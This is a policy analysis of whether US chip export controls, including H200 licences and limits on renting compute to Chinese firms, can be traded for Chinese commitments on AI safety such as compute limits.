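The United States cannot preserve its chip leverage just by refusing to use it. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls to 21% from 34% a year earlier. Alibaba is training its next generation of models on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks this progress explains why Xi, who regularly raised export controls with Biden, now seems less troubled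 by them.

Market share exaggerates how independent China has become. Its companies buy domestic chips partly because the United States won't sell them the best American ones and Beijing limits purchases of the rest. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips. The Standard reported in May that shortages had forced many Chinese AI services to ration access. So American leverage is probably shrinking, but slowly enough that Washington doesn't have to accept a bad deal now for fear of having nothing to offer later.

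China's response to Nvidia's H200 chip shows that the value of an offer depends on exactly what it contains. By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but Nvidia had not delivered any. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the licensed chips were still not shipping in September. The Chinese government at first resisted the imports because it did not want to depend on American suppliers, and later let a few companies buy limited quantities. Bessent said in November that orders were still scarce. If China hesitates to take these chips when Washington asks for no safety commitment, it will not accept a compute limit to get them.

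Better chips would be worth more to China, but they would also do more to close the gap. Rented computing time is a more promising offer because a supplier can cut it off. Chinese companies were already using it on a large scale. The November rules require data centres to get an American licence before they rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese customers. A licence that lasted a few months at a time and required the data centre to monitor for large training runs would suit a safety deal well, although the rules were not designed for one.

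Chinese leaders would dislike depending on a chip supply that Washington could stop at any time. They might accept it for a few years while domestic production grows, but the agreement would then last only as long as the shortage. A compute limit meant to last decades would need some other benefit to keep China in it.

### Has Washington already spent its leverage?

The Trump administration has treated chips mainly as a trade and security matter. Greer explained the H200 decision as a balance between protecting technology and profiting from foreign markets, and did not mention AI safety. The decision weakens a later attempt to trade chip access for safety commitments, because Chinese negotiators have seen the United States license a restricted chip for commercial reasons and can expect it to do so again if they wait.

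The Busan truce creates a larger problem. Both countries agreed to pause new export controls, so China has in effect been exchanging its own restraint on minerals for American restraint on technology. Triolo reports that Chinese officials regard any new American controls as a breach and would retaliate strongly with restrictions on rare earths. If Washington now offered to lift the November rules in return for a safety commitment, Beijing would see this as a demand for a second concession in exchange for restraint it had already secured.

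Chinese officials also have reason to doubt that an American promise on chips would last. The Commerce Department issued the November rules three days before Trump met Xi. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that different American agencies have "different practices". Congress may further limit what the president can offer. The Match Act, which the Senate has added to its annual defence bill, would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to follow American limits on selling chip-making equipment. A president cannot trade away a restriction that Congress has written into law, as Nixon and Kissinger learned when Congress took control of the link between Soviet tariffs and emigration.

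However, the United States still has concessions to offer after earlier deals. The H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, and the November rules gave Washington a new restriction it could relax. Whether China would make concessions in return depends partly on how strictly the United States enforces the rules, because a company that can still rent computing power through an intermediary does not need a licence.

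November's events also give some support for keeping the subjects separate. The United States tightened its chip controls, but China still discussed AI safety in Shenzhen that week and extended its pause on mineral curbs a few days later. If safety talks had depended on chips, as the Chinese side wanted in Geneva, the new rules could easily have ended them. The incident channel is most useful when relations are bad, so both countries benefit from protecting it from disputes over Nvidia.

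Some future agreements may still need to include chips. Countries can agree on incident warnings and testing methods without them, but China would probably want something in return for a compute limit, and rented computing power is among the few things that China wants and the United States can take back. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida. If Trump relaxes the rental rules there to keep Chinese minerals flowing, the United States will have less to offer when it wants a limit on training.
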